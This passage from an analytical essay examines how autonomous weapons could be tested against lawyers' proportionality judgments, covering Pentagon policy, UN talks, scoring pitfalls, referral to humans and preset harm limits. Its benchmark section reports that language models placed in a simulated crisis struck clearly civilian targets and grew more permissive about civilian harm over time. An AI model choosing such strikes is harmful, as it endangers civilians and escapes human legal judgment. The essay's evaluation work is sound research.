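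Those tests measure whether the weapon does what the commander intends. A weapon could pass them even if it carried out a plan that most legal advisers thought excessive. The directive addresses that danger separately, by requiring the people who authorize and operate these weapons to follow the law of war and by involving the Pentagon's general counsel in the legal review. It also makes one official responsible for developing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets no threshold for agreement with legal advisers.

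Some weapons don't need the senior approvals, including systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. Lawyers would rarely disagree about shooting down a missile, so this exemption also makes sense on legal grounds. It is harder to justify the directive's exclusion of systems that aren't weapons. Software that only advised a commander on whether seven deaths were excessive would apparently fall outside the directive, even if the commander always took the advice.

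Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had pointed out that Pentagon policy under the original 2012 version didn't use that phrase, require a human in the loop, or ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version still asks only for "appropriate" judgment, which a commander might exercise some time before the weapon picks its target.

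The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, though it doesn't describe what that judgment would involve.

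Outsiders can't see how reviewers apply the directive. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through its review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Reviewers may already ask how many civilian deaths a system would accept, but there is no public evidence that they do. Confusion over terms makes the review even harder to follow. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approvals, yet people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with neighboring terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

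International rules are at an earlier stage. The UN's talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that diplomats have not agreed on a definition of the weapons they are discussing. In September, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats feared the US and Russia would prevent agreement. In October, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 30 days of negotiations over 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 163 countries then voted for a UN resolution that showed broad support for controls.

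In November, the governments agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft them, but left open whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Until there is a text, the talks impose no test, so a government could comply with every rule now in force without comparing a weapon's output with a legal adviser's judgment.

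### What an accuracy score hides

Suppose a buyer tests a weapon against lawyers' judgment using 100 strike files. Qualified lawyers all agree on 70 of the files and split 60 to 40 on each of the other 30. For each file, the buyer picks one of these lawyers at random and marks the weapon correct if it gives the same verdict.

A second lawyer taking this test would score about 86. He would match on all 70 clear cases but on only 52% of the 30 contested ones (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which adds 15.6. A machine that always gave the majority's verdict would match on 60% of the contested cases and score 88. No machine can do better on average unless it can identify which lawyer she drew.

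Two much worse machines come close. One gets every clear case right but decides the contested cases at random, with even odds, and the other follows the majority on the contested cases but gets three clear cases wrong.

| Who takes the test | Clear cases (of 70) | Contested cases (of 30) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another lawyer | 70 | 15.6 | 85.6 |
| A machine that follows the majority | 70 | 18 | 88 |
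| The coin-tosser | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| The blunderer | 67 | 18 | 85 |

A salesman could truthfully say that either of the bottom two scores within a point of a human lawyer. But the blunderer gives three verdicts that all the lawyers would reject, and the coin-tosser gives none. One of the blunderer's mistakes might be to approve an attack on a working hospital, and its score would be the same if it had instead refused to bomb an ammunition dump.

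The mix of clear and contested files can also decide which machine scores higher, so a vendor who is allowed to choose the test files can determine the result. Suppose the blunderer still failed on one clear case in 23. If the buyer had collected 30 clear cases and 70 contested ones, the blunderer would score 71% and the coin-tosser 65%. With 970 clear cases and 30 contested ones, the blunderer would score 94.6% and the coin-tosser 98.5%.

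The scores also depend on chance, because a different lawyer marks each file. If the buyer drew the lawyers again, either machine's score would typically change by almost three points. She could remove that noise by giving the machine credit for the share of lawyers who agreed with it, so that a majority answer on a contested case earned 0.6 of a point. But the expected scores would stay the same, so the two bad machines would still be tied.

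### A benchmark with two kinds of target

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, is a published test that avoids a single score. Drinkall put three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 (all now out of date), in charge of countries in a simulated crisis. Over several turns, each model chose actions from a fixed list, which included strikes on civilian objects and on "dual-use" sites that serve both civilians and the military. Drinkall ran 90 simulations across three regions.

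All three models attacked clearly civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 did so most often, averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Few lawyers would defend such strikes, and the result is worse because the models didn't have to recognize anything through smoke or a poor camera.

Drinkall acknowledges that the benchmark's grey area for dual-use strikes has no counterpart in the law, under which a power station either is a military objective or isn't. But a test-maker often can't tell which without knowing what the station supplies that week.

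Drinkall also assigned every civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties. The average was 28.4 for Llama 3.1's strikes and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5's. He took the idea from the US casualty cut-off values, which were reportedly 30 in Iraq in 2003 and 35 in Afghanistan in 2008. These cut-offs would make a poor pass mark because they weren't legal limits, and because an average of 28.4 can include individual strikes far above 30. Drinkall doesn't propose a correct average, and he says he isn't measuring the models against objectively correct answers.

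Across the models, the average expected harm per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. Separate test files like the buyer's would not reveal this rise, because a machine might pass every case in isolation and still become more permissive as a war goes on. The rise isn't necessarily an error, since commanders may reasonably accept more harm when the stakes grow. To find out, researchers would have to put legal advisers through the same simulations and see whether their tolerance for harm rose as steeply.

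The models were ordinary commercial versions, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. His design still goes further than a test he describes by Mavi and colleagues, which counts how often models refuse openly unlawful orders. A model could refuse an order to bomb a school and still pick the school from a list if nobody had pointed out the problem.

### Scoring the clear cases alone

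The buyer could likewise report separate scores for the two kinds of case. On the clear cases, the coin-tosser would get 100% and the blunderer 96%, and she could refuse to certify any weapon that failed a case on which all the lawyers agreed. This is the most useful available fix, but it takes more files than one might expect.

A machine that misjudges one in 25 clear cases would still have about a 6% chance of judging 70 correctly in a row. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 clear cases and no errors. Clear cases are at least easy to label. But the test files also have to resemble the cases the weapon will meet, and those can change. An enemy who learns that the weapon never fires at ambulances will start using them for military purposes.

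She also has to know which cases are clear, and a small panel will mislead her. If lawyers in general split 60 to 40 on a case, a few of them may happen to agree about it:

| Lawyers on the panel | Contested cases that look unanimous (of 30) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 |

If three lawyers reviewed each file, more than a quarter of the contested cases would be misclassified as clear. The machine could then fail certification for giving an answer that 40% of the profession would give. Using ten lawyers would nearly solve this problem, but each file would then need ten opinions.

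Agreement among even ten lawyers might only show what is clear to people with their training. A panel that followed the US reading and one that followed the ICRC's could each be unanimous about Joseph Lawrence, the People's Front's economist, and give opposite answers, so the same weapon would pass with one panel and fail with the other. A panel drawn from both schools would class his case as contested, which is the right result if more than one government is supposed to rely on the certificate.

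### Scoring the contested cases

For the 30 contested cases, the buyer could compare the machine's verdicts with the spread of a panel's verdicts, as DARPA's In the Moment programme does. She might accept any verdict that at least a fifth of the lawyers gave. This test catches the blunderer's three mistakes, because nobody on the panel would have made them. But the coin-tosser passes easily, because both possible verdicts on a contested case have plenty of support.

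That result is odd, because nobody would keep a legal adviser who ignored the facts and tossed a coin. She doesn't need to know the right answer to test whether the machine ignores the facts. She shows it the same depot twice, once with five expected deaths and once with ten. Whatever the lawful limit is, a machine that approves the strike at ten must also approve it at five. A machine that tossed coins would approve the strike at ten and reject it at five in a quarter of such pairs, so there is a 99.7% chance that it would make this error at least once in 20 pairs.

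She could build many tests of this kind. The verdict shouldn't change if she lists the same facts in another order or gives the town a different name. If the target becomes more valuable, the verdict should stay the same or become more favorable. De Wijze and colleagues applied these sensitivity and robustness checks to human experts.

Passing these tests is necessary, but it shows little about a machine's proportionality judgments. Machines built to imitate Lawyers A and D could both pass, even though D would accept forty times as many deaths as A. Testers can use the tests to detect a machine with no standard, but not to choose between two standards that real lawyers hold.

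### Handing contested cases to a person

Engineers could avoid that choice by having the weapon decide only clear cases and refer the rest. The directive already requires something similar for time and place, because a weapon that can't finish within its limits must stop or ask the operator. But the weapon would have to recognize contested cases, and the best model in Bazaid and Zubiaga's comparison did this only modestly better than chance.

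If a weapon's software correctly flags 80% of contested cases and wrongly flags 10% of clear ones, it would refer 24 of the 30 contested cases in the buyer's files, and seven of the 70 clear ones, to a person. It would decide the other six contested cases alone, and nobody would know they were contested. The designers could make it flag more cases, but then the person on duty would receive so many easy ones that she might start approving them by reflex. Jones's account of the table tennis paddles in Baghdad suggests how quick such approvals can become.

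The weapon also needs a default for when the enemy jams the radio. If it holds fire whenever lawyers disagree, it is in effect following the strictest lawyer's standard. In the fuel depot case, that would rule out any strike expected to kill more than one civilian. Many people would accept that, but an army that expects jamming in its next war will want to know how many lawful attacks the default would prevent.

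Experts will still disagree about the cases referred to them. If a case splits lawyers 60 to 40, the answer will depend on who is on duty. But the commander can ask questions, request another pass by the drone or wait an hour, which a verdict from software doesn't allow. Investigators will also know afterward who decided.

### Limits that a commander sets in advance

A commander can exercise judgment before launch instead. Schmitt proposed something like this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to people who wanted to ban these weapons. He doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage by themselves, but he thought that people could program cautious limits on civilian harm for particular kinds of target and adjust them as the campaign changed. He argued that such weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that commanders remain responsible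 for using them only where their limits make sense.

The proposal makes the disputed number visible, so an inspector could ask why a brigade had set its limit for fuel depots at four deaths, and a legal adviser could object before anyone was killed.

The best reply to Schmitt is that a target's value can change faster than anyone updates the table. The enemy tank in Coble's example is worth much less once the battalion stops attacking. If a commander allows five civilian deaths for it at dawn and the attack ends at noon, a weapon that has lost contact will still apply that limit in the afternoon. Schmitt would presumably set the limit low and let it expire after a few hours, which seems workable for short missions.

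Civilian deaths can also add up under a per-strike limit. Attacks on 200 depots, each expected to kill four civilians, could kill 800 without exceeding the limit once. A human commander who saw the total growing might stop and ask whether the 150th depot still mattered, but the weapon would continue unless someone had also set a limit for the whole campaign.

Armies will resist disclosure, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly because enemies could exploit the limits. An enemy who learned that the limit for a rocket launcher was five civilians could park each launcher beside six. A government could still show its limits to a parliamentary committee in secret, or publish them after the war. Much of what the public knows about the American cut-off values comes from leaked documents and personal accounts, so disclosure now depends mostly on who decides to talk. Any published figure would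 also need to be labelled as the army's policy, because readers would otherwise take it for the law.

### Whether a machine may make the judgment at all

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for letting machines decide more. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack against encoded legal rules and blocks it if any rule forbids it. The software also compares expected civilian harm with a value for military necessity and searches for a weapon or an angle of attack that would do less damage.

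Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though he didn't claim they would be perfect. His reasons were that robots feel neither fear nor anger and can hold fire until they are sure. Waiting to see what a man is carrying could get a soldier killed, but a robot might only be damaged.

That is a serious argument about distinction, since experts usually agree about a misidentified target once they know the facts. The best reply is that "better than a human" needs a standard of comparison. If a soldier would refuse a strike expected to kill five civilians and the robot would approve it, Arkin can't call either of them better without saying what the limit should be. His governor takes the value of military necessity as an input, so a person has to supply that value, as in Schmitt's proposal.

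The ICRC's proposed rules would keep autonomous weapons from facing most of these judgments. Its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) calls for a binding treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. The treaty would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians. It would also limit how long and how widely they operate and require a human who can step in. A weapon under those restrictions would mostly face clear cases, since it would not have to classify money changers and there would usually be little civilian harm to weigh against destroying a tank.

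Arkin's argument is also the best reply to the ICRC. Many wars are fought in cities, where these restrictions would leave decisions to tired, frightened people whose judgments vary as much as they do now. If a machine could tell fighters from civilians more reliably than a young soldier can, a ban on machines targeting people would lead to some civilian deaths that the machine would have prevented. Nobody has shown that a machine can do this in a real city. A ban would make it harder to find out, but the people most at risk from testing one there would be civilians who hadn't agreed to it.

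Other critics hold that proportionality can't be delegated even in principle. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that nobody could program a machine in advance for the endless variety of situations in which it would have to weigh lives against military gain. Marco Sassòli, a law professor whom Drinkall quotes, argues that "only human beings are addressees" of this body of law, whatever the technology can do. A missile can't violate Additional Protocol I, so responsibility for a disproportionate attack has to be traced to a person who planned or decided on it.

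In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement in the same place. He authorized his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

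Ramos concludes that AI may inform such decisions but must not make them in close combat, because it computes rather than judges. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The best argument against his conclusion is his own story, in which a trained officer with every advantage he could have asked for still made an error. Ramos allows that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. Because the error was one of identification, the case offers little evidence about who should weigh civilian deaths.

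His account is more persuasive on responsibility. When the panicked call came over the radio, somebody could say at once that he had made the decision. The experts' disagreement strengthens the critics' argument about responsibility but weakens the claim that humans judge better. If lawyers all gave the same answer about seven deaths, a government might reasonably let a machine repeat it. Since they don't, whoever picks the answer is making a choice that other competent people would reject, and the families can fairly ask who made it. Schmitt would reply that the officer who set the limit can be identified, which is true if somebody recorded who set it.

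### Certifying the process

Certifiers who can't agree on the correct verdicts could check how a company builds and updates its weapon, much as Cohen would judge an army by the steps it takes. Wood and Hamilton want militaries to place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms to give advice whenever the company asks. Review would then happen during development instead of at the end.

Their main reason is speed. Fielded models benefit from retraining on recent data from the war, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in the data or training can also alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. If reviewers first see the system when it is ready for deployment, they will be behind from the start, and any fault they find may force the company to redo every version it has built since.

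The same problem arises after a weapon is certified. The directive requires a new senior review when a system's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved, but it doesn't list changes to expert labels. Suppose a company keeps the same software and target list but replaces a pool of lawyers who mostly follow doctrine A with one that mostly follows doctrine B. After retraining, the weapon would classify every refinery the opposite way. An official might consider this a substantial change to the algorithm or a routine update.

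Certifiers also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. CSIS's essay on defining autonomy treats the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Minab strike is a good reason to do so, because the fault lay in a database entry that testing the missiles would not have checked.

Advisers who work inside a company should catch problems earlier, but they may find it harder to object. After a year working beside the engineers, an adviser would in part be reviewing her own suggestions. Wood and Hamilton present the arrangement as adding no oversight, and because the company decides when to ask for advice, it can avoid questions it doesn't want answered. Having someone else conduct the final legal review would be safer.

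Giving each company its own adviser creates another problem. Adams might advise one drone maker and Baker another, and they would disagree about how to classify a mechanic who repairs an armed group's trucks. Both companies could document every step and pass inspection, and the army would then own two certified drones that classify the same mechanic differently.
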